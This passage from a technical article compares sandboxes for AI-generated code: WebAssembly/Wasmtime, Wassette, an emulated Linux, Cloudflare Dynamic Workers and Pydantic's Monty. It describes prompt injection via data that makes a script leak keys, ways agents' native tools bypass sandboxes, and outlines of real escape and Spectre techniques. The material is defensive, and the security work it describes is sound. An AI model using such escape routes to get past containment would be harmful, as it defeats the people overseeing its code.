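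Scripts also run more slowly in this sandbox, because MicroPython interprets them and itself runs as WebAssembly, with checks on memory access and possibly a fuel counter. The slowdown hardly matters for adding up a few thousand rows, but it makes the sandbox a poor choice for heavy calculation.

In his announcement, Willison asks "Should you trust my vibe-coded sandbox?" ("Vibe-coded" means that an AI wrote the code with little human review.) He released the package as an alpha version and says only that it "might finally have all of the characteristics" he wanted. Wasmtime provides the isolation, so a mistake in the AI-written code would not normally let a script reach outside its linear memory. But his caution is reasonable, because that code sets the limits and connects the host functions, and a mistake there could give a script access he never intended. The package also cannot yet meet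 his requirement for robust, supported software, which takes time and other users.

### Wassette: components as tools for agents

Willison's sandbox runs a script that a model has just written, while Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* describes using WebAssembly for tools that an agent downloads. Wassette fetches components from online registries, runs them in Wasmtime and offers their functions to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A component's typed description lists its functions and their inputs, so Wassette can turn the component into a tool automatically.

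In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to load a component that fetches web pages, and approves the download. The user then asks for a summary of an article on a Microsoft website. The component starts with no network access, so Copilot asks the user to let it reach that one domain. Once the user agrees, the component can fetch the page. With only that permission, a malicious component could not send the user's login keys to another domain.

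Microsoft first had the user switch off Copilot's built-in tools for fetching pages so that Copilot would use the new one. Switching them off also matters for security, because Wassette restricts only the components it runs, and an agent that has another, unrestricted fetching tool can use it to bypass the domain list. Wassette's grants also depend on a person reading each request, and Anthropic's figures on approval prompts give little reason to expect that people will.

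Microsoft acknowledges that models react differently to permission errors and that a user may need to tell the agent to fix them. Existing programs need porting before they can run as components, which Microsoft calls the biggest barrier to adoption. Porting everything that a coding agent runs would be a large job.

### A whole Linux inside WebAssembly

In November 2026 Willison released a prototype that avoids porting by running an entire operating system inside WebAssembly. Node.js runs v86, a program that imitates a PC's processor, as WebAssembly (Willison, 2026, *External sandboxes for coding agents*). Alpine Linux, a small version of Linux, runs on v86, and the agent's commands run in Alpine.

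The agent can still have a real shell, because the shell's system calls go to the Linux kernel inside the sandbox, which has only the resources the host supplies. Compilers, native libraries and ordinary Linux packages can run there too.

The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends it commands through a local connection. Willison provides instructions for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. As with Wassette, the agent's ordinary tools would bypass the sandbox, so the command for starting Pi turns them off. The user chooses which folders the sandbox can read and whether it can also write to them. The sandbox has no network access by default, but the user can add a proxy with an egress allowlist and credential injection.

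Willison argues that such a sandbox does not depend on any model's judgment, unlike the automated checkers in Claude Code and Codex. He thinks this is especially useful for people who want to run cheaper or local models, which make more mistakes and are easier to attack with prompt injection.

The main drawback is speed, because the emulator has to translate or imitate every instruction a Linux program runs. A short script may run acceptably, but compiling a large project would be painfully slow. The emulated PC is also 32-bit, so it cannot run 64-bit-only software, and no program can use more than 4 GiB of memory.

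The prototype also restricts access less precisely than the sales component with its single host function, and in this respect it is more like a virtual machine. Every command in the sandbox shares the same folders and network destinations, so a package's installation script can alter any project file that the agent can. Commands inside the sandbox therefore have ambient authority, although it covers much less than the user's whole computer. Willison also released two versions that use other virtualization software and accept the same commands, so a user can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

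### Wasmtime's security advisories

Wasmtime had only four security advisories in 2025. GitLab describes three of them. Two were for bugs that let guest code crash the host, and the third concerned an unsafe function for host programs. None of these flaws gave guest code access to the host. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11* (Crichton, 2025) announced November's fixes and gave their highest severity as low.

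By 4 December 2026, public databases had listed at least 28 advisories for the year. Most concerned crashes, resource exhaustion or leaks that needed unusual settings. At least eight were more serious, with five critical flaws in Wasmtime's compilers and three in its file functions.

Twelve of the advisories appeared on one day. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) explains that the Wasmtime team found eleven of them with language models during a three-week search. AI agents looked for mistakes in the code, then tried to confirm each one by building a working attack. Two of the flaws were critical. One let guest code read and write the host's memory, but only if the host had chosen Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime does not use by default. The other was in Cranelift on ARM64 processors, which are common in phones, recent Macs and cloud servers. The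 compiled code checked one address and then used a different one. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that the attack failed if the host had left on the default protections against Spectre, a processor flaw that leaks data.

Wasmtime's developers already used two demanding methods to find such mistakes, fuzzing and formal verification. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, but the fuzzing service they used did not support ARM64. Three other flaws involved text passed between components, where the fuzzing covered only valid text. Formal verification proves mathematically that Cranelift translates instructions correctly, but the proof covered an older version of the compiler. When the developers updated the proof, the verification found the same critical ARM64 bug that the language models had found.

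The team found nothing new in the third week of its search, but in October the Bytecode Alliance disclosed two more escapes in the Cranelift compiler, each rated 9.9 out of 10. Delgado (2026), in *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes*, explains that in one, very large functions caused the compiler to confuse one value with another. The other affected ARM64 and involved the jump table, a list of places where a program can continue. If the table had more than about 256,000 entries, the program could jump to a location chosen by the attacker. According to vuln.today, that mistake had been in the code since 2020. On 4 December OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) reported a fifth critical flaw, rated 9.8, in which very long jumps could go to the wrong place.

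The file flaws were simpler to exploit. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) announced a fix for one that let guest code empty a file it had permission only to read. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes another that let guest code overwrite a read-only file by first creating a second name for it in a writable directory. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) records the third, rated 8.8, in which an extra slash at the end of a path or link let guest code escape its directory. WASI handles are designed as capabilities, but the runtime still has to interpret paths and check read-only settings, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a permission checker.

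These flaws threaten some hosts more than others. An attacker generally needs to supply a WebAssembly module to exploit the compiler flaws. Willison's sandbox always runs the same module, the MicroPython interpreter, and the model supplies only Python text, so a malicious script cannot give the compiler an enormous function or jump table. Wassette is much more exposed because it compiles components that strangers may have published. The file flaws could affect either design if the host grants access to directories.

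As of late October, The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) found no reports of attacks using that month's two escapes. Neither flaw had a workaround, so hosts had to upgrade. Wasmtime supports every twelfth version for two years and the others for two months. One of the two-year versions lost support in August and received no fix. Hosts on a supported version still have frequent patches to apply. Version 36, another two-year version, went from patch 5 in January to patch 24 in December.

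WASI's documentation describes its isolation as stronger than that of a typical operating system process, because guest code gets none of the host's permissions by default. That is true of the access the code starts with, but Wasmtime usually runs guest code inside the host's process, so a successful escape can expose everything in that process. In Willison's case, that would be the Datasette application and its databases. A host can limit the damage by running Wasmtime in a separate process with few permissions and no passwords, though this makes the program somewhat slower and more complicated.

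## Cloudflare Dynamic Workers: handing functions to an isolate

The sales component could send its summary only because the host had given it a function to do so. Cloudflare sells a service, Dynamic Workers, that is built around such functions and uses JavaScript isolates instead of WebAssembly modules. The service grew out of code mode, a practice in which a model writes one program instead of making many separate requests to outside tools.

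### Code mode

An agent normally uses outside services through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in a special format, then stops. The program running the model makes the call and adds the result to the model's text. The model then continues. In a task with ten calls, the model reads all ten results, often just to copy part of one into the next call.

*Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, explains the alternative that Cloudflare introduced in September 2025. The host converts the available tools into typed TypeScript functions, each with a comment explaining what it does. It gives the model these functions and a single tool for running code. The model writes a program that calls the functions, and a sandbox runs it. Each call goes back to the host, which forwards it to the right service. The model then receives only what the program printed.

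Varda and Pai found that agents could handle more tools, and more complicated ones, this way. They suggest that models have learned from millions of real programs but only a small set of artificial tool calls. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta report that converting one set of tools into a TypeScript interface reduced the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by 81%.

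The saving depends heavily on the task. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an extreme case, Cloudflare's own API, which has more than 2,500 operations. Describing each as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the leading models could read at once. Cloudflare instead provides two tools, one for searching the descriptions and one for running code, which together take about 1,000 tokens. An agent that makes one simple call would gain much less. Cloudflare labels its code mode library experimental and advises caution in production.

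Code mode also changes what the model reads, because a program can add up a column of sales figures without showing the model every cell. An instruction hidden in a cell reaches the model only if the program prints it. But the host has to run a program that nobody has reviewed. Varda and colleagues warn against running it directly inside the host application, because a malicious user could easily prompt the model to write an attack.

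### Loading the sales script

Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026) announced the service on 24 March for all paying customers of Workers, Cloudflare's platform for running small programs on its servers. Each program, called a Worker, runs in an isolate of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A running Worker, the host, can create a Dynamic Worker from guest code supplied at that moment.

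A host could run the sales script like this:

```js
// In the host Worker
export class SalesTask extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async readSales() {
    return this.env.FILES.get(this.ctx.props.file);
  }
  async postSummary(text) {
    await sendReport(this.env.REPORT_KEY, text);
  }
}

// When the model has written its script
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-12",
  mainModule: "summary.js",
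  modules: { "summary.js": generatedCode },
  env: {
    TASK: ctx.exports.SalesTask({ props: { file: "sales.csv" } }),
  },
  globalOutbound: null,
  limits: { cpuMs: 200, subRequests: 5 },
});
await worker.getEntrypoint().run();
```

The first part defines two functions that run in the host. `readSales` fetches one file from the host's storage, and `postSummary` sends text to the reporting service, using a helper function that adds the service's password.

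The call to `load` creates a new isolate and puts the generated code in it. The inner `env` lists what that code receives, here one object called `TASK`. Setting `globalOutbound` to `null` cuts off the network, so JavaScript's usual functions for making requests and connections throw an error. The `limits` line stops the code if it uses more than 200 milliseconds of processor time or makes more than five outgoing requests. The last line runs the code.

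Inside the isolate, the script can call `this.env.TASK.readSales()` like an ordinary library function. `REPORT_KEY`, `FILES` and the contents of `props` stay in the host and are not exposed to the script.

Workers have no local disk, so the user's home directory and private key are on a different machine. The secrets at risk are the host's password for the reporting service and every other file in `FILES`. The script has no function for reading the password or those files. It also cannot make `readSales` open another file, because `readSales` takes no path. The three serious file flaws in Wasmtime all depended on guest code supplying file names.

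Setting `globalOutbound` is easy to forget, and omitting it is dangerous. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* documentation, if the host leaves it out, the guest code inherits the host's network access, which usually means the whole public internet. This gives the guest code ambient authority over the network, whereas an omission in most capability designs leaves a program with too little access.

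A host can also load code with `get`, which takes an identifier and may reuse an isolate already running the same code. Reuse saves time for an application that receives many requests, but anything one request leaves in memory may still be there for the next. For one-off scripts, `load` creates a new isolate every time, so a malicious script cannot stay in memory and affect later users, as it could in mcp-run-python.

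### Why a stub is close to a capability

The `TASK` object is a stub, a stand-in for an object on the host. When guest code calls a method on the stub, the runtime sends a message to the host, which runs the real method and returns the result. This is a remote procedure call.

Cloudflare's *Bindings* describes the design as capability-based. A stub has the properties of a capability. It refers to one object and carries the right to call that object's methods. It has no global identifier, so guest code cannot get a stub by guessing a name or number and must be given one. Kenton Varda designed the protocol that Cloudflare uses for these calls. In an online discussion, he describes it as an object-capability protocol and traces it to earlier capability systems (Nagra, Varda and Leslie, 2025).

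Stubs also separate programs more finely than Deno's flags can. A Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same machine as its host, often on the same thread. In Deno, code that shares a thread also shares permissions, but two Cloudflare isolates on the same thread can hold completely different stubs.

The host attenuates access by writing a wrapper class that exposes only some of what the host can do. `SalesTask` wraps a whole file store but lets guest code read only one file. The host can add further restrictions inside each method. For example, `postSummary` could reject any text longer than 500 characters, which would keep a script from sending the entire sales file as its summary, though not from sending a few customers' records. A method could also check whether the host has withdrawn permission, which would make the stub revocable, like the forwarder Alice gives Bob.

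Cloudflare's documentation includes a wrapper that lets many customers share one storage system. Each customer's Dynamic Worker gets a stub with a hidden prefix, such as `customer-12`. When the guest code asks for `settings`, the host adds the prefix and a colon and looks up `customer-12:settings`. Without the colon, customer 1 could ask for `2settings` and the host would look up `customer-12settings`, which is the key for customer 12's `settings`. As with paths in WASI, an unforgeable reference does not help if the host incorrectly resolves the names passed with it.

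Varda and Pai prefer wrappers to filtering network traffic. A filter has to determine what every possible request to a service would do, while a wrapper contains only the operations the host's author chose to write. Wrappers also show the model which functions exist, so it doesn't have to guess which requests a filter would block. Some existing libraries need ordinary web requests, and for those the host can route the guest's traffic through its own function, which can block requests or inject credentials.

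### Functions that grant too much

Functions converted from tools can still give guest code broad access. In Varda and Pai's example, the host connects to a documentation service and automatically gets four functions, one of which fetches the content of any web address. Guest code could use that function to send data out by putting it in the address of a page on an attacker's server, even though Varda and Pai describe the sandbox as totally isolated from the internet.

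Cloudflare's two-tool server grants broader access. It gives the model's program one function that can send an authenticated request to any of the 2,500 operations, including those that change a website's firewall. The isolate has no files, no environment variables and, by default, no other network access, but what the function can do depends on the access token's permissions. Carey explains that users choose these permissions when they connect their agent. A user who approves everything is in much the same position as PocketOS, whose token allowed far more than its task required.

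Varda and Pai also write that with this design the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That is true of keys that stay in the host, as long as guest code can't escape the isolate. But if a key is in a file that guest code is allowed to read, the code can pass it to any function that accepts text.

### Cloudflare's cost claims

Varda and colleagues put an isolate's start-up time at a few milliseconds and its memory use at a few megabytes. For a container, they put both figures in the hundreds. They summarise this as about 100 times faster to start and 10 to 100 times more efficient with memory. These are Cloudflare's own figures, and the announcement does not describe a test method or name a container product. VentureBeat repeated them as the company's claims. The announcement also quotes a customer, the app-building company Zite, which says that Dynamic Workers beat the other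 platforms it benchmarked and that it handles millions of runs a day, but gives no measurements.

The claims are plausible, because a new isolate starts inside a process that is already running, while a container needs new processes and a file system. But a model usually takes seconds to write a script, so a user who runs one script may hardly notice if it starts a few hundred milliseconds sooner. For a company with a million users, each with an agent, memory use matters more than start-up time. Varda and colleagues also argue that sandboxes that start quickly improve security, because developers are tempted to reuse a slow-starting container for several tasks, which lets one task interfere with the next.

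Cloudflare charges $0.002 for each Dynamic Worker created in a day, after the first 1,000 a month. It waived this charge from launch until 26 May 2026. Each call to `load` counts as a new Dynamic Worker, so a million one-off scripts would cost about $2,000, plus ordinary charges for requests and processor time.

The launch announcement also said that the service had no limit on how many sandboxes could run at once. By August, the documentation listed two limits. A single request to an ordinary host Worker can have at most four different Dynamic Workers running at once. If the host uses Cloudflare's Durable Objects, which are Workers with lasting storage, all requests to one object share a limit of ten. A service can still run a very large number of sandboxes by spreading them over many requests or objects, but the limits affect an agent that tries to run twenty scripts in parallel.

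### Bugs in V8 and the shared process

The main objection to isolates is that they rely on V8, a large and complicated program, as a security boundary. Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. A bug can also expose more, because isolates share processes. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of customers can share one process. If guest code can read memory outside its isolate, it may be able to read other customers' data or its own host's secrets.

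Giving every customer a separate process, as Chrome does with websites, would greatly reduce this risk. Cloudflare's *Security model* estimates that this could easily take ten times as much processor time, because each machine switches between thousands of small programs every second. Cloudflare therefore adds several other defences around V8.

One defense is fast patching. V8 is open source, so attackers can study a security fix as soon as Google publishes it and attack anyone who has not installed it. Cloudflare builds a new version of its runtime automatically, and after a person approves it, the update reaches production in under 24 hours. Google had earlier announced cutting the same delay for Chrome from 33 days to 15. Fast patching does not protect against bugs that attackers discover first.

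The second is an outer sandbox around the whole process. Cloudflare removes the runtime's access to files and the network after it starts but before it loads any customer's code. This uses the same Linux features as containers but can be stricter, because a container normally needs some files to start its program, while the Workers runtime has already started and needs none. The process can reach the outside only through other programs on the machine, which check each request. An attacker who took over the process would still have to get past those programs, but could already read the memory of every isolate inside it.

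Cloudflare groups each machine's Workers by how much it trusts them and runs each group in separate processes, so that a malicious Worker has fewer valuable neighbours. A customer on the free plan never shares a process with a large business customer. This protects customers from one another, but it does less to protect a host from hostile guest code, because a Dynamic Worker often runs right beside the host that created it.

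Cloudflare has also strengthened the separation between isolates in the same process. *Safe in the sandbox* (Corry and Gupta) describes two measures from 2025. The first is the V8 sandbox, where objects refer to each other by their distance from a fixed starting point instead of by a full memory address, much as in WebAssembly's linear memory. Even a corrupted reference therefore points inside the isolate's own region.

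The second uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and blocks access from code with the wrong label. Cloudflare has about 12 labels available and originally gave each isolate one at random. If a bug let one isolate try to read another's memory, the processor would block about 92% of such reads, because the two would share a label one time in 12. A blocked read also stops the script and alerts Cloudflare. Cloudflare now arranges the labels so that guest code reading past the end of an array, a common kind of attack, cannot reach another isolate with the same label. These protections assume that attackers cannot run their own machine code, which could switch the keys off.

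### Spectre: leaking data without a bug in V8

Spectre attacks exploit the processor instead of V8. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts doing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it used may remain in its cache, a small area of memory that is faster to read. A malicious program can cause the processor to use secret data during a wrong prediction, then time its own memory reads to work out the secret one bit at a time.

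Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledges that no complete defence against Spectre exists for isolates, processes, containers or virtual machines. Cloudflare tries to make the attack too slow to be useful. In a Worker, the clock does not advance while code is computing, and a program cannot use multiple threads to build its own clock. Cloudflare also watches for the unusual processor activity that Spectre attacks cause, and moves suspicious Workers into separate processes.

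In research from 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl and Pedersen's team made a remote timing attack work in production, which Cloudflare's security documentation says the company had been unable to do, even with help from outside experts. The team used one Worker to steal a login token they had planted in another. They read up to 12 bits per second with more than 99% accuracy, 360 times faster than the 120 bits per hour of an earlier attack. At that speed, an attacker who knew where to look could read a 256-bit key in under half a minute.

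The attacking Worker used a server elsewhere on the internet as its clock. The monitoring failed partly because it moved a suspicious Worker only after the current run had finished, and an open connection could keep one run going for hours. The constant network traffic also made the processor activity look like that of an ordinary busy program. According to eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*, the attack needed neither a flaw in V8's software nor a conventional sandbox escape.

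Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the technique against its customers. It has improved the monitoring. The V8 sandbox and memory keys, both added after the research, block the attack as demonstrated, but Schwarzl and Pedersen write that neither fully protects against Spectre and that other variants may work.

This attack would be hard to run in a Dynamic Worker with no network access, because the Worker could not contact an outside clock directly. A low limit on processor time would also leave little chance to repeat the measurements. But a host function that contacts an outside server could restore access to a clock, which is another reason to supply few functions and limit what each can do.

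### Running isolates without Cloudflare's service

Cloudflare publishes the core of its runtime as an open-source program called workerd, which also supports Dynamic Workers. A company can run it on its own machines with the same stubs and network settings. Cloudflare warns in its documentation that "workerd is not a hardened sandbox" and tells users to run it inside a virtual machine or something similar if the code may be malicious.

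Running workerd alone provides V8's isolation and the capability design, but not Cloudflare's outer sandbox, its separation of customers by trust, or the monitoring that moves suspicious Workers. Cloudflare modified its internal version of V8 to give each isolate a memory key, so other builds may not have this protection. Anyone running workerd must also handle updates themselves, and a fix that Cloudflare would install within a day may wait weeks for someone to notice it. Developers who embed V8 directly in an application face the same gaps.

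A small company can replace some of these layers fairly easily. It doesn't need to fit thousands of customers on each machine, so it can run each user's code in a separate process or microVM. This loses some of the speed and memory advantage of isolates. The stubs are still useful, because a virtual machine by itself does not restrict which customer's records a script may read.

### The restriction to JavaScript

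Varda and colleagues call JavaScript "the only catch". Dynamic Workers also accept WebAssembly and Python, but Cloudflare warns in its documentation that Python is much slower to start and strongly recommends JavaScript for one-off generated code. Before loading code, a host must convert any TypeScript to JavaScript and bundle any packages the code needs. Cloudflare provides a library that does both.

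Cloudflare argues that the choice of language matters less now that models write the code, since they know JavaScript as well as any other language. This is convincing for the sales script, which needs only a few lines to add up a table and post the result, but less convincing for work that depends on existing software. An isolate has no shell and cannot run compiled Linux programs, so a coding agent cannot use it to build a project or run most test suites. Cloudflare offers a partial substitute, a library that keeps files in a database and gives guest code methods for reading, searching and editing them. By default, if one write in a batch fails, the library undoes the others. Cloudflare also sells containers for work that needs a complete Linux environment.

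Data analysis is the other large gap, because neither JavaScript code nor code in Willison's MicroPython sandbox can use pandas. VentureBeat reports that the language restriction drew criticism soon after launch, including from the podcast host Alex Volkov, who had been excited about the service until he read that part of the announcement.

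## Monty: a Python interpreter built without access to its host

Models usually write data-analysis scripts in Python, but Dynamic Workers are slow to start Python and MicroPython supports only part of it. Pydantic's Monty is a new Python interpreter built without the dangerous parts of the ordinary one. For years, developers have instead tried to run guest code in ordinary Python or JavaScript and forbid the dangerous parts, and the code has repeatedly escaped.

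### Why restricting a language from inside keeps failing

Almost everything in Python is an object with links to other objects. A number links to its class, and from there a program can find every other class Python has loaded. A function links to the global variables of the file that defined it, and an error links to a record of the code that was running when it occurred. These links can lead to functions that open files and start programs. A host can delete the name `open`, but the function still exists, and guest code may reach it through other links.

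Many hosts therefore check guest code against a list of forbidden names. Such a list fails if it omits one route. The checker also usually scans the program's text before it runs, so it can miss a name that Python assembles at run time. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) records this flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. PraisonAI advertised three layers of defence around generated code, but only two were on by default. Guest code could bypass both by building a name at run time and using a text-formatting function to read an object's attributes undetected.

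The workflow tool n8n, which lets users add Python steps to automated tasks, had a similar problem in January 2026. In CVE-2026-0863, guest code combined text formatting with error handling to get past the restrictions and run arbitrary Python. An attacker could take over the whole installation if n8n ran the code alongside its main program, but only the container if n8n ran the code in a separate one. A second Python escape, CVE-2026-49444, followed the same year.

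JavaScript objects form the same kind of web. The vm2 library, which many Node.js applications used to run untrusted scripts, had to wrap every host object that guest code could touch, including the errors and promises (stand-ins for results that are not ready yet) that the engine creates by itself. One unwrapped host object was enough for an escape. After a run of critical escapes, the maintainers abandoned vm2 in July 2023 and pointed users to a library based on separate V8 isolates. They later revived vm2, and in January 2026 they fixed another critical escape, CVE-2026-22709, which involved promises.

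### What Monty leaves out

Pydantic wrote Monty in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory bugs, without reusing any code from CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Monty has no code for opening a connection, starting a program or loading a native library. Pydantic's security guide describes these operations as absent from the interpreter rather than blocked. Guest code can therefore follow every link from every object without finding anything that reaches the host.

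Monty can therefore allow features that other Python sandboxes ban. It supports `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, because the new code has the same access and limits as the code that called them. Names assembled at run time are harmless for the same reason.

The rule of no ambient authority has two exceptions. By default, guest code can read the clock and gets some randomness from the operating system. Pydantic calls the time a weak capability because it lets guest code measure how long things take, which timing attacks such as Spectre depend on. A host can freeze the clock at a fixed moment.

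Any other access comes from the host, which can supply functions, selected objects and mounts. A mount makes a folder on the host's disk appear inside the sandbox under a path the host chooses.

### Running the sales script

A host could run the sales script with this Python program:

```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty, MountDir

def post_summary(text: str) -> None:
    if len(text) > 500:
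        raise ValueError("summary too long")
    send_report(REPORT_KEY, text)

limits = {"max_feed_duration_secs": 1, "max_memory": 20_000_000}

with MountDir(host_path="task-input", virtual_path="/data",
              mode="read-only") as mount:
    with Monty(request_timeout=10) as pool:
        with pool.checkout(limits=limits) as session:
            session.feed_run(
                generated_code,
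                mount=mount,
                external_lookup={"post_summary": post_summary},
            )
```

The folder `task-input` holds only a copy of the sales file. The function `post_summary` runs on the host, where a helper adds the reporting service's password. The model, told about the folder and the function, might write this:

```python
total = 0
for line in open("/data/sales.csv").read().splitlines()[1:]:
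    region, amount = line.split(",")
    total += float(amount)
post_summary(f"Total sales: {total:.2f}")
```

Monty first parses the script, or works out its structure, using the parser from Ruff, a popular tool for checking Python code. If the script uses a part of the language that Monty rejects, Monty stops here, before running any of the script. Otherwise, Monty translates the script into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and runs them in its own engine.

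When the script calls `open`, the engine pauses and sends the host a description of the file operation. The host finds the mount that covers `/data` and supplies the file's contents, and the engine continues. When the engine reaches `post_summary`, a name the script never defined, it sends the host a request to resolve the name, and the host supplies a stand-in for the function. Calling the stand-in pauses the engine again. The host runs the real function and sends back its result, and the script resumes as though it had called an ordinary Python function. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* describes this pause as the package's defining feature. If a script ends with an expression, such as `total`, the host also receives its value.

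The lines that the hidden text added to the script now fail. No mount covers the user's home directory, so opening the private key raises an error. The script cannot contact the attacker because Monty has no networking module to import. The 500-character limit stops it from sending a long sales file to the reporting service in one call, but it could send the file in pieces over repeated calls to `post_summary`. Even if the host allowed only one call, the script could still send false figures or a few customers' records.

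An import statement gives generated code no extra access either. If neither Monty nor the host provides the module, Monty looks for a Python file of that name only where the script could already open files, and runs that file inside the sandbox. In Deno, by contrast, a script could import a settings file it had no permission to read.

### Folders and objects as capabilities

A Monty mount confines guest code to one folder, much as a preopened directory does in WASI. Monty also refuses links with absolute targets, even if the target is inside the mount. The host opens the folder once and keeps that handle, so renaming or replacing the folder does not change what the guest code can reach. Pydantic's *Worker execution* explains that if the host looked up a path each time, guest code with write access could redirect it by renaming things inside the mount.

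Besides read-only and read-write mounts, Monty has an overlay mode that keeps guest code's file changes in memory and discards them after the run. This suits a script that needs to write temporary files.

A host can attenuate an object by listing what guest code may use. In an example from Pydantic's security guide, a script can see a bank account's owner and balance and withdraw money, but cannot close the account. The lists are empty by default. If a permitted method returns another host object, the call fails unless the host has also decided what the script may do with that object. This rule addresses the weakness in vm2, where guest code could escape the sandbox through a single unwrapped object.

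The host can revoke access to a function between runs in the same session. Even if a script has stored its stand-in for the function in a variable, each call goes to whatever function the host currently lists under that name. If the host replaces the entry with something harmless, every stored copy calls the replacement, as with Alice's forwarder.

A carelessly written host function is as dangerous in Monty as in Wasmtime or a Dynamic Worker, so Pydantic tells developers in its guide to check the arguments a script passes to host functions as they would any untrusted input.

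### Memory and time

Monty counts the memory its process requests and can refuse a request before allocating any. A script that tries to create a trillion copies of a letter gets an error immediately. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the package in May, and its limits on time, memory, number of allocations and recursion appeared to work as described.

The time limit does not count time the script spends paused while it waits for the host, so a slow database query does not use up the script's allowance. A separate limit on the number of pauses stops a script that calls a host function endlessly. The host should also set `request_timeout`, a deadline for each exchange, so that it kills a process that stops responding. Monty has no such deadline by default when it runs on the host's own machine.

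These allowances reset with each new piece of code in a session, so a host that accepts many pieces must track the total itself. The host should also discard a session after a memory or time limit stops code running in it, because Monty leaves the session open and later code may appear to work while using damaged data.

### Saving a run and resuming it

Because Monty pauses completely when a script calls a host function, the host can save the paused script as a snapshot, a block of bytes containing its variables and its place in the program. The host can load the snapshot days later, in another process, and continue from the same line. The sales script could stop at `post_summary` while a manager reads the exact text to be sent, without any process staying open. In Willison's MicroPython sandbox, by contrast, the interpreter has to keep running to preserve its variables.

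A host must protect snapshots from tampering, because Monty doesn't check who made them. A snapshot carries its own resource limits and can include requests for the host to run functions, and a corrupted one may crash the process or produce wrong results. Pydantic recommends keeping snapshots in trusted storage or signing them cryptographically.

### Worker processes

Early versions of Monty ran inside the application that used them. Pydantic moved it into separate worker processes because of a problem in the parser, which comes from Ruff. Pydantic's *Logfire sandboxes* explains that a line of code with tens of thousands of additions could crash the parser and the whole application with it. Ruff's developers decided that a tool for checking code did not need to survive deliberate attacks, and Pydantic agreed. Now a crash ends only the worker, and the application gets an error message and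 a new worker.

Each worker starts with no environment variables, so passwords stored there never enter its memory. The host treats every message from a worker as untrusted, in case guest code has taken the worker over. However, Monty reuses a worker for 1,000 sessions by default to save time. A script that took over a worker could spy on later sessions, so a host serving customers who do not trust one another should set that number to one.

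Running Monty in a separate process adds little delay. By Pydantic's measurements, a new sandbox is ready in under a millisecond if the application has already created its pool of workers.

### The missing parts of Python

Monty supports functions, loops, simple classes, error handling, text formatting and asynchronous code. It rejects other features listed in Pydantic's *Limitations*, including generator functions, the `del` statement and classes that inherit from built-in types such as errors. It includes about thirty standard modules, many only in small part. Pydantic left out modules for networking and subprocesses on purpose, but others, such as `enum` and `string`, are unfinished.

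Models can often work around a missing feature. When Willison tried an early version in February 2026, he wrote in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* that he expected a model to read the error message and rewrite its code. In October, Pydantic compared ordinary tool calls with code mode on five of its own applications. On long tasks, seven of the eight models succeeded at least 92% of the time when writing code for Monty. The weakest, GPT-6 Luna, succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 14% using tool calls. Monty's Python subset is evidently large enough for scripts that mostly call a host's tools, at least in applications that Pydantic designed.

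Third-party packages are a bigger obstacle. Guest code cannot install them, so pandas is unavailable here too. Pydantic found that a few of its own code-mode tasks needed full Python or a complete virtual machine, and built a way to run CPython in a cloud sandbox through the same interface as Monty. A host that switches to CPython loses all of Monty's restrictions and depends entirely on the container or virtual machine around it.

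### Three public bounty rounds

Pydantic has invited the public to attack Monty in three rounds, called Hack Monty. In the first two, anyone could send Python code to a public server and try to read a secret in a file or an environment variable.

| Round | Dates in 2026 | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | From 20 April | $5,000 | Escape in under 48 hours |
| Two | Late May to early August | $10,000 | No escape and no payment |
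| Three | August | $20,000 | No result in Pydantic's November product page |

Round one drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses and led to 65 submissions. Pydantic paid the full prize to Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs, who ran machine code on the server and read the secret environment variable.

Pydantic also paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of AISLE, another security company, for finding a weakness in the server's simulated file system that did not reveal either secret. Pydantic traced a file-system problem in the same round to one of its own helper classes. The class's developer admitted that its interface was so bad that he had misused it himself. The mistake was in the code connecting Monty to its host, which developers have to write for each application.

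The workflow company Prefect and the AI company Hugging Face helped fund round two. Participants reported crashes, compatibility problems and unusual cases where resource limits did not work properly, but Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* records no vulnerability that crossed the sandbox boundary.

For round three, Pydantic put the new worker design behind a remote server and offered to pay anyone who escaped a mounted folder or crashed the server itself. *Hack Monty* says there was no second sandbox behind Monty. *Agent Sandboxes*, the November page for Pydantic's hosted version of Monty, says the round ran through August but doesn't give the outcome.

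Pydantic had planned to release version 1 after round three and to remove its warnings that Monty was too early to use. By 24 November Monty had reached version 1.7.0, which Pydantic (2026) labels "Production/Stable". The release of version 1 alone does not show that nobody escaped in August, since Pydantic could have fixed a flaw before releasing it. A continuous bounty programme has replaced the rounds.

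### The bug behind the first escape

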